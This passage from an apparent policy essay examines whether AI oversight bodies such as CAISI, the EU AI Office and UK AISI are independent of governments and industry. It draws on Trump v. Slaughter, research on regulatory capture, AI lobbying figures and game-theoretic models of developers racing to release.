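Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and presidents had been creating such agencies together for well over a century. She argued that some decisions should not depend on who is "disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". According to DLA Piper (2026), the agencies that the dissenters thought were exposed include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, two of the American bodies most similar to an AI safety regulator.

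On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Trump had tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook over alleged mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that five justices upheld the protection because the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of presidential control. They also held that a governor must receive notice and a hearing before removal. Roberts wrote, as quoted in ABA Journal, that otherwise a president could remove a governor "at any time, for any reason".

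An AI regulator is unlikely to qualify for this exception. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to look for founding-era precedents when they consider other agencies, and the First Congress regulated nothing like AI. Even the exception for the central bank is contested. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

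### What Congress could still build

A body that only investigates and reports might keep an independent head. The majority in *Slaughter* wrote that Congress may still set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform. An institute that tested models and reported to Congress could qualify. But the justices did not say where the boundary lies, and forcing a company to hand over a model might already count as executive power. The legally safest institute would test only what developers agreed to show it. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot fine anyone, may be an early test of how far the ruling reaches.

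Working oversight needs both independence and stop authority, which are now hard to combine in a single federal agency. Congress could still make it harder for a president acting alone to use an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including Senate confirmation, procedural rules, a minimum number of members present and a supermajority for decisions.

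If an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to act, the president's party could not act alone. But the president could stop the commission from acting at all by dismissing the other two members and leaving their seats empty. This is plausible, since the FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled.

Such a deadlock would stop new releases if developers needed the commission's approval. If developers could instead release a model unless the commission objected, a supermajority requirement would protect them from a vindictive president, but it would not protect the public if the president were negligent.

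Congress would also have to plan for a court striking out the protection. Roberts noted that in earlier cases the Court had removed the unconstitutional protection and left the rest of the agency intact. A commission that Congress had made powerful because it was independent could therefore lose its independence but keep its power. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, warned that this is difficult to undo. A simple majority in Congress can give an agency power, but a president can veto a bill that takes it back, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress could try to prevent this by providing that an AI agency's strongest powers lapse if a court removes its protection.

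The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may also raise doubts about whether Congress can protect less senior officials from being fired, including those whom agency heads appoint and even ordinary civil servants. If those protections fell, the people running the tests would have the same reason as their director to worry about displeasing the president.

The ruling interprets the powers of the federal president, so it does not apply to state governments. Californians elect the attorney general, who enforces SB 53, separately from the governor, and neither the governor nor the president can dismiss the attorney general.

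### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI lost no protection under *Slaughter* because it never had any. An Associated Press story of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but the events it reports make "independent" hard to defend.

In April the administration hired a director for CAISI and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has also been acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

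The Associated Press learned of the informal reporting line to the White House from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account fits The Information's earlier report about the centre's co-managers. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

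Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the gap in publication could have a more ordinary cause, such as the lack of a permanent director. But outsiders would see the same gap if someone had suppressed a finding.

A written rule against political interference would at least give staff something to cite when they refused an improper request. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has just deleted such a rule from its scientific integrity policy, according to *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026). The deletion followed a Census Bureau report with ties to a think tank aligned with Trump, and had no evident connection to AI.

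An administration can also change what the centre looks for. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the government redirected the centre in 2025 towards standards and innovation, with evaluations concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. There are good reasons to start with demonstrable risks, but loss of control is harder to demonstrate, and a centre with those instructions might give it little attention even if its staff considered it urgent.

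Defenders of the closer link to the White House argue that it could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and cannot order anyone to do anything. An official the president listens to might achieve more than a neglected office in the Commerce Department. But the centre's influence would then last only as long as the White House welcomed its findings.

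### The AI Office and UK AISI

EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a French minister has no authority to tell the AI Office to be lenient with a French developer. Nothing comparable protects the office from the Commission. The Commission holds the formal powers that the office uses, but it also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce its other parts to act independently, but it doesn't make the AI Office independent of the Commission.

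A competition case suggests how trade concerns can interfere with enforcement. In September 2025, news reports said that the European Commission had held back a fine on Google after the EU's trade commissioner objected, while the EU was waiting for lower American tariffs on cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine days later, so the objection seems to have delayed enforcement without preventing it. An unannounced decision not to open a case would be much harder to detect than a delayed fine.

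UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute establishes it. That made it quick to set up, but also lets a minister redirect, merge or close it without asking Parliament to change the law. In February 2025 the technology secretary replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. Its staff have more protection than the institute itself, because the law requires the civil service to recruit on merit and to work impartially for whichever party governs.

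Custom can sometimes protect a regulator's independence when statute does not. Gorsuch mentions that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, never had formal protection against dismissal, yet presidents generally treated them as if they did. That custom had decades to develop, whereas UK AISI has existed only since 2023 and has not yet had to publish anything that seriously embarrassed the government that funds it.

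The table below scores the three bodies, with the Federal Reserve's board for comparison. A score of 0 means the government of the day decides more or less freely, 1 means a legal rule or another institution limits it, and 2 means strong legal barriers restrict it. The first two rows refer to the head of each body.

| | CAISSI | AI Office | UK AISI | Federal Reserve Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 0: the administration chooses | 0: the Commission chooses | 1: civil-service rules require selection on merit | 1: the Senate must confirm the president's choice |
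| Dismissal | 0: one director lasted only days in 2026 | 1: EU staff law protects officials, but the Commission can move them | 1: employment rules protect officials, but a minister can close the institute | 2: only for cause, after notice and a hearing |
| Budget | 1: Congress appropriates the money | 1: the European Parliament and national governments approve the EU budget | 0: ministers allocate it, normally with a majority in Parliament behind them | 2: it pays its costs from its own income |
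| Instructions | 0: the department and the White House | 0: the Commission, though not national governments | 0: the technology secretary | 2: none on monetary policy |
| Publication | 0: no known guarantee | 0: the Commission decides | 0: no statute guarantees it | 2: the board decides |

These scores measure how exposed a body is to government interference, and a government may choose not to interfere. CAISSI and UK AISI both score 0 on publication, but UK AISI still publishes its findings.

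### Why elected control has a claim

The majority opinion in *Slaughter* gives a serious reason to hesitate before responding to those zeros with an independent AI regulator modeled on the Federal Reserve. Voters can't dismiss an independent commissioner, and if they also can't hold the president responsible for the commissioner's decisions, no elected official has to answer for a bad one. An agency that can halt a major industry will also need legitimacy, and democratic control is one source of it.

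Insulating an agency from the president does not remove politics either. The majority quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the dissenters, which observed that such insulation tends to strengthen Congress's hold over the agency. According to Gorsuch, William Humphrey, the commissioner behind the 1935 case, was a former congressman who seems to have owed his post to party loyalty, perhaps helped by ties to the lumber industry. Humphrey publicly called the agency an instrument of oppression, and President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him for opposing the New Deal.

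The argument for elected control is stronger for large, visible choices than for the daily work of testing. A voter has one vote to cover wars, taxes, schools and everything else, and can't use it to punish a government for a weak, unpublished evaluation. An accident may also happen years after the evaluation, under another president. Elected control therefore depends on the government publishing its test results, because voters need them to judge its work.

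One sensible compromise would protect the people who establish the facts and let an elected politician decide how to respond. An independent institute would test a model, send its full findings to a legislative committee by a fixed date, and publish a version that left out anything useful for building weapons. A minister would then decide whether to stop the release and would have to explain the decision. The minister could still ignore the findings but could not hide them. In the United States, this design would have a better chance of surviving *Slaughter* than an independent commission with the power to stop a release.

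It would work badly in an emergency, because a tester who found something alarming would have to wait for a politician to decide. It also assumes that facts and decisions can be neatly separated, although judging whether a model is "too dangerous" involves both.

### Oversight as coercion

A government can go too easy on developers, but it can also use oversight to punish a company it dislikes. Gorsuch agreed that presidents must control executive officers but worried about how many powers presidents now hold at once. Gorsuch wrote that a business out of favour might survive an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but perhaps not one combined with an FTC rule against its trade practices, a workplace-safety case and a prosecution.

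Gorsuch also gave a real example from September 2025, when the FCC's chairman objected to a late-night television host's remarks and suggested there would be "additional work" for the agency if broadcasters did not act. An AI regulator would have even more room to apply this kind of pressure, because a company can seldom prove that its model is safe enough.

Coercion also weakens the rules. Suppose a government punishes a disfavoured company with probability *r* whatever the company has done, and that the company can lose *L* only once. If the company obeys the rules, its expected loss is *r* × *L*. If it cuts a corner, its expected loss is (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × *q*) × *L*. Only the difference gives it a reason to obey:

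(1 − *r*) × *p* × *q* × *L*.

When *r* is 0.5, the rules deter the company half as much as they would under an impartial overseer. They deter a company the government favours even less, because its *q* is close to zero.

The best-known American case involving a frontier developer is the dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department but barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of its products.

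Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The department replied that it had no plans for either use and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. The department later argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation.

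Two federal courts reached different interim decisions. In March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, suspended the measures while the litigation continued, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate statute while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

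The Pentagon was entitled to buy its AI elsewhere, and a military has decent reasons to dislike a supplier's conditions, but the designation is harder to defend. Congress had created such powers mainly to guard against sabotage by adversaries. Shortly before the designation, the department had threatened to use a Cold War production law to make Anthropic supply its model on the department's terms. A government would be unlikely to force a company it suspected of sabotage to supply the armed forces. Retaliation therefore explains the threat and the designation together better than fear of sabotage does, although officials may have had both motives.

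But the Pentagon acted as a customer and a security authority, so the case is only indirect evidence about safety oversight. An independent AI regulator could not have overruled the defence secretary, and the protection Anthropic got came from a judge. The case matters more for deciding what powers to give a regulator that the president controls. If the same administration could also have withheld approval from Anthropic's next model, it could have hurt the company just by delaying the review.

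In June Anthropic nevertheless proposed giving the government that kind of power. Clear legal grounds, written reasons and quick court appeals would reduce the risk of abuse. If a regulator could refuse a model only for failing a test it had published beforehand, it would find it hard to punish a critic, but also to respond to a danger that no test anticipated.

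## Independence from the industry

An oversight body that ministers cannot pressure may still come to serve the companies it oversees. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture. Many people use the term for any decision that pleases an industry, which makes capture easy to allege and almost impossible to disprove.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). According to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and firms buy with campaign money, jobs and help in getting out the vote. Firms often want rules that keep out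 competitors more than they want subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Voters seldom resist, because a rule worth millions to one company costs each voter very little.

Stigler's evidence was weak. In the 1930s, American states with short railway hauls, where trucks competed most directly with trains, set stricter weight limits on trucks. Stigler took this as a sign that the railways had obtained protection. But as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, states with long hauls may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. The theory also fits poorly with what happened after Stigler published it. Congress passed environmental and consumer rules that industry had opposed, and then deregulated airlines and trucking.

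Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. By their definition, capture happens when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should:

- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
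- show that the industry deliberately sought the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence that a regulation benefits the industry does not meet this standard, because nearly every regulation makes somebody better off.

The definition also separates capture from ordinary consultation, honest agreement and incompetence. If a developer explains that a proposed test would not work and the regulator corrects it, the rule has moved towards the developer's wishes without moving away from the public interest. An official who concludes from the evidence that a model is safe enough may honestly agree with the company, and would have decided the same if the company had wanted the opposite. An incompetent regulator harms the public without anyone having arranged it. Its mistakes will probably fall on both sides, sometimes burdening companies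 needlessly, whereas a captured regulator's mistakes mostly favour the industry.

The 737 MAX shows how hard it is to tell whether a regulator has been captured. Boeing's plan to avoid calling MCAS new is good evidence of the company's intent. But the FAA officials who let Boeing drop MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know about its redesign, so Boeing had kept them ignorant rather than captured them. The FAA managers who overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour look more like captured regulators, although an outsider would still have to rule out honest disagreement.

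Stigler mainly had in mind industries that obtain regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Critics accuse AI companies of both.

### Money, information and a shared outlook

The most familiar way to capture a regulator is with money. Companies hire lobbyists and donate to the politicians who control the regulator's budget and powers. They can also threaten a regulator with lawsuits or political retaliation, which may work on an official who could never be bribed. Spending records show that a company lobbied or donated, and usually what it wanted. To establish capture, one would also need a decision that went the company's way and some reason to think it would not have done so otherwise. One could compare the outcomes of two similar proposals, only one of which the industry fought.

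A regulator that depends on companies for information can go wrong even if no one spends money to influence it. The AI Office mostly relies on what developers declare, and under OpenAI's plan CAISSI would develop its testing methods together with the companies it tests. Both arrangements create an opportunity for capture, though neither is itself capture. An internal message about steering officials towards tests that a company's models pass might be evidence that the company had used the opportunity. Outsiders could also give the regulator independent data on a question it had already answered using company data, and see whether its answer changed.

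Regulators and companies may also come to see the world the same way. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public while supervising the railways in name only, and to increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it is evidence only of what Olney predicted.

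Regulatory capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to prove, because it requires showing that officials adopted the industry's view without new evidence and that companies encouraged that view for their own benefit. In AI, many officials, outside evaluators and developers' employees came from the same small research community, so they may have agreed before there was anything to regulate. That common background could make officials too trusting of a developer's safeguards, or too ready to believe its warnings about the technology.

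### Two supervisors for the same bank

People also suspect capture when officials move between a regulator and the industry. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014), an unusually careful study of American banks, provides some of the evidence on this.

Comparing supervisors is usually difficult because banks can choose their supervisor. A bank with something to hide may pick a lenient one, and a researcher then can't tell whether its good ratings reflect its condition or the supervisor's leniency. But under a 1994 law, state and federal supervisors took turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. The schedule did not depend on a bank's health, so neither supervisor should have systematically examined banks when they were in worse condition.

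Each examination ended in a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It covered the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Using examinations from 1996 to 2010, Agarwal and colleagues counted who had changed the ratings:

| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal supervisors | Made by state supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
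| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal supervisors made about 1.6 times as many downgrades as state supervisors, and 2.7 times as many at banks where the federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

The leniency probably did harm. States with a wider gap between the two supervisors' ratings had more bank failures. When the gap in a bank's past ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40% more likely to get into severe difficulty later.

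But the study suggests that state supervisors went easy on banks largely because they worried about local jobs or lacked skill, which does not fit the usual account of regulatory capture. They were more lenient where the local economy was doing badly, with local unemployment having the largest effect, and where the state spent less on training and had fewer experienced examiners. They were tougher in states where more examiners later found jobs in finance. California's officials oversee companies that matter a great deal to the state's economy, so they could also be tempted to be lenient, even if no company pressures them.

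The rotation gives good evidence that the two kinds of supervisor behaved differently, but weaker evidence about why. The explanations rest on comparisons between states, which may differ in other ways. The researchers also treated the share of examiners who moved to finance, taken from online CVs, as a sign of both examiners' quality and revolving doors. If good examiners are tough and also get good job offers, their toughness could hide some favours to future employers. Comparing state and federal supervisors would also miss any deference they shared, and the study left out the largest banks.

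### Officials who leave for the industry

A regulator's employee who hopes for a job in the industry might go easy on potential employers, or might try to impress them by being formidable.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found harmful favouritism towards future employers among American patent examiners. The patent office assigns applications within each technical field roughly at random, and many examiners later join the law firms that file them. Across more than a million applications, those who did had granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They had also granted 6.2 to 11% more to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which suggests they were favouring other potential employers too.

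Other results suggest that job prospects explain some of this favouritism, though friendship or a similar view of technology could also play a part. The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to look for work, while examiners who stayed did not. The patents granted to future employers also seem to have been worse, since they received 21 to 27% fewer citations. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anyone made an explicit deal, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern.

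deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. They followed 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the commission had been tougher than their colleagues. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation instead of the median, damages were 28% higher. The commission's lawyers were also more likely to have named the chief executive as a defendant and to have seen criminal proceedings follow.

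Some results, however, were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former colleagues. The study also covers only cases that the commission brought, so it would miss a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by dropping an investigation.

Both results can be right, because the two jobs create different incentives. A patent examiner decides alone whether to grant a firm's request, and refusing it annoys a potential employer. A trial lawyer argues in front of people who might later offer a job, and they want to hire litigators who win. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also reports that the effects differ from agency to agency.

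A government tester of frontier models has something in common with both. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw that the developer missed has demonstrated the skill the developer wants to hire. But much of the work consists of judging ambiguous results about one of a few potential employers, usually out of public view, where leniency would be easy and very hard to detect. With so few developers and testers, nobody could repeat the patent study for AI soon, but oversight bodies could make it possible later by recording who judged which model and where those people worked next.

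### The record in AI

AI companies are spending more on lobbying. The figures below come from lobbying disclosures. Those for the first half of 2026 are from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises the Financial Times, and Meta's for the third quarter are from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
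|---|---|---|
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |

Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also overtook the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported another jump in the industry's spending in the third quarter, as the prospect of regulation grew. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept up their pace from the first half, they would together spend $11.5 million in 2026, more than CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million.

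Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November midterms. Some of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and some to groups that do not disclose their donors, so the true total could be higher. Campaign Legal Center, which advocates limits on such money, compares this spending to the cryptocurrency industry's earlier campaign against strict regulation.

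The donors do not all want the same thing. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides are openly trying to shape regulation, but no one can tell from the donation totals whether the money changed any official's decision or harmed the public.

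In Europe, developers had a more direct way to influence the rules. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts completed it in July 2025, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting. In April 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had received privileged access, including separate workshops with the drafters. Critics also objected that the third draft made it optional for developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which had previously been mandatory.

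Developers have to apply the code, so it is reasonable to consult them in detail. The change to the list of risks did reduce developers' work, but the drafters may have made it because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Determining how much influence developers had would require comparing successive drafts with their private requests. Meta refused to sign the finished code, so at least one large company did not get what it wanted.

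People move between AI companies and public bodies in both directions. UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead research, and the original US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, as its head of safety. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between lawyers who had come from private firms and their colleagues, although this is weak evidence about AI.

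The guide to California's SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues discloses that six of the 17 people in its writing and advisory groups have since taken new jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI, both of which the law covers, and Michael Chen is at the California Office of Emergency Services. According to the guide, all three did their work on it before they moved. People who understand a new law are useful to both companies and agencies. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that a prospective job affected the guide's advice, but readers can use it to look for such an effect.

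### The charge that safety rules protect large laboratories

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, and blamed it for state laws that were hurting start-ups. Others have said similar things about large AI developers in general. The charge has four premises:

1. Safety rules impose costs that do not shrink much with the size of the company.
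2. These costs keep small developers out and so protect large ones.
3. Large laboratories exaggerate the dangers of AI in order to obtain such rules.
4. The rules do the public more harm than good.

If someone could also show that the laboratories' lobbying helped produce the rules, this would be capture even by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

The first premise is mostly true. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that useful safety rules can still favour established firms. American law requires drug trials, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

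Whether the second premise holds depends on which companies a rule covers. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. However, SB 53 applies its main duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which the same cost would be less than 1% of revenue. Duties that start-ups do not have seem unlikely to keep them out of the market. The law could still hurt start-ups if it made the models they build on more expensive, or if legislators later lowered the threshold.

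The charge is much more convincing against a system like the one Anthropic proposed in June, in which the government could block models that fail its tests. A large developer could spread the cost of preparing for those tests over many products and survive a delay, while a start-up with a single model might run out of money waiting. Exempting small companies would solve that problem but leave their models untested, even though small companies can also build dangerous models.

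The third premise is about motive, for which there is little direct evidence. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its business might benefit from rules that its rivals find harder to follow. It might also believe its own warnings, and a company can have both motives. The charge does not fit the behaviour of the industry as a whole well. If safety rules reliably protected large companies, large companies would probably want them, yet Meta set up political committees to fight state AI rules. The critics' motives are no purer than Anthropic's, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups and has an interest in opposing rules that might burden them.

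Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. People who think the dangers are imaginary will see only drawbacks in a safety rule, while those who think frontier models could help cause a catastrophe may accept a less competitive market to prevent one. Scientists outside the companies, such as Yoshua Bengio, share many of the laboratories' concerns, and the incidents of 2026 showed that at least some of the danger is real. A rule can be worth having even if a company supported it for selfish reasons.

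The same standard applies to the opposite accusation, that developers who fund campaigns against AI rules are capturing the government. Their spending and intentions are public, but their critics still have to show that officials weakened or abandoned a particular rule because of that spending, and that the rule would have served the public.

### Less regulation or better regulation

One response to the risk of capture is to give regulators less power. Frontier AI closely fits Stigler's theory, because a few companies have billions at stake while the benefits of safety are spread over everyone. Companies would have a strong incentive to influence an agency that could halt a competitor's model, and once they had learned to use it, they would defend it. It might therefore be better to rely on competition and on lawsuits after harm occurs.

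Defenders of this view can point to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares. Carpenter and Moss consider it probably the closest American case to fully proven capture, though they find the evidence of the airlines' role incomplete. Congress began to remove those controls in 1978 and later abolished the board, but it kept the FAA's safety rules. A cheaper airline can bring down high fares by entering the market, but lawsuits and competition are poor remedies for a catastrophe whose damages could be many times what the responsible company can pay.

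Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, which reduces a rule's net benefit to the public, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than if there were no rule. Suppose a rule would bring a net benefit of 100 without industry influence. If influence destroys 30 of that, capture is weak, and repealing the rule would lose the remaining 70, whereas reform could recover up to 30. If influence destroys 120, capture is strong. Even then, repeal is a strange remedy for corrosive capture, because it gives the industry the rest of what it wanted. The public might do better to replace the agency.

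Abolishing a regulator does not end the industry's influence. Without one, developers decide for themselves how much safety is enough, and their lobbyists concentrate on the legislature.

The alternative is to design regulators that are harder to capture. Mehta proposes expert groups that would respond to reports of danger from AI developers. The groups would be independent of the developers, though developers' technical staff could serve in rotation, subject to recusal rules. Oversight bodies could also publish their contacts with companies, and legislators could require some technical advice to come from people no developer pays.

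A second overseer also helps, but it matters whether the two work in parallel or take turns. Before the 1994 law, state and federal supervisors both examined the same banks every year. Agarwal and colleagues found that once the two began to alternate, ratings became more lenient relative to those of similar banks. If UK AISI and CAISI both tested a model and recorded their conclusions before comparing them, a large difference would at least prompt someone to ask why. If they took turns, the more lenient one would be the only check half the time.

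An obvious response to the patent study's findings is to make officials wait before joining a company they oversaw, but Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that this can deter talented people from working for the government. Waiting periods would be a particular problem at the AI Office, because its recruits on temporary contracts will need another job, and the companies they oversee are among the most likely to offer one. Permanent posts or pay during the waiting period would reduce that pressure.

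## What pushes developers to release and what holds them back

Overseers have less to do if developers have their own reasons to be careful. Developers do have some, but two incentive problems weaken those reasons. A developer pays for only part of the harm it might cause, and it falls behind competitors whenever it slows down. Solving one problem would not solve the other.

### Harm that other people pay for

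Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion by releasing a model, but the release carries a 2 percent chance of an accident that would cost society $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is $20 billion, twice what the developer would earn. But bankruptcy limits the developer's own loss to what the company is worth. If it is worth $300 billion, it expects to lose only $6 billion, which is less than it would earn, so it releases the model.

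Nobody in this example has misjudged the risk. In the earlier arithmetic, the company's loss when an overseer acts, *L*, can't exceed $300 billion, however good the overseer is at noticing violations and acting on them. But at these odds, the company would hold back only if it stood to lose more than $500 billion.

The example leaves out the benefit to users. If they gained $15 billion beyond what they paid, the release would bring society $25 billion in benefits against $20 billion in expected harm, and the company would be right to go ahead. But it would still spend too little on safety. If $5 billion of extra safety work halved the chance of the accident, it would spare society $10 billion in expected harm but save the company only $3 billion. A company that considered only its own finances would skip the work.

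### The race between developers

Now suppose a court could make developers pay for all the harm they cause. Two developers, A and B, each have a new model and can release it now or spend three more months making it safer. The table shows what each expects to earn, in billions of dollars, after subtracting $4 billion in expected damages for a developer that releases now.

| | B waits | B releases now |
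|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 12 |
| **A releases now** | A earns 12, B earns 2 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

A earns more by releasing now, whether B waits (12 instead of 10) or also releases now (5 instead of 2). B faces the same choice, so both release now and earn 5 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the real companies in July.

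Competition that lowers companies' profits often benefits their customers. Here the rush costs the two developers $10 billion in total, mostly in damages for accidents. Society benefits overall only if users gain more than $10 billion from having the models three months earlier.

If each developer expected to pay a penalty of more than $7 billion for releasing now, waiting would be the better choice whatever the other did. At $6.5 billion, each would wait only if it trusted the other to wait. So a moderate penalty can get both to wait if each can check that the other is waiting.

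### How rivals and information change the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

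A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting precautions when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at

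*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness.

The next table gives the probability of disaster for *μ* = 2, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
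|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

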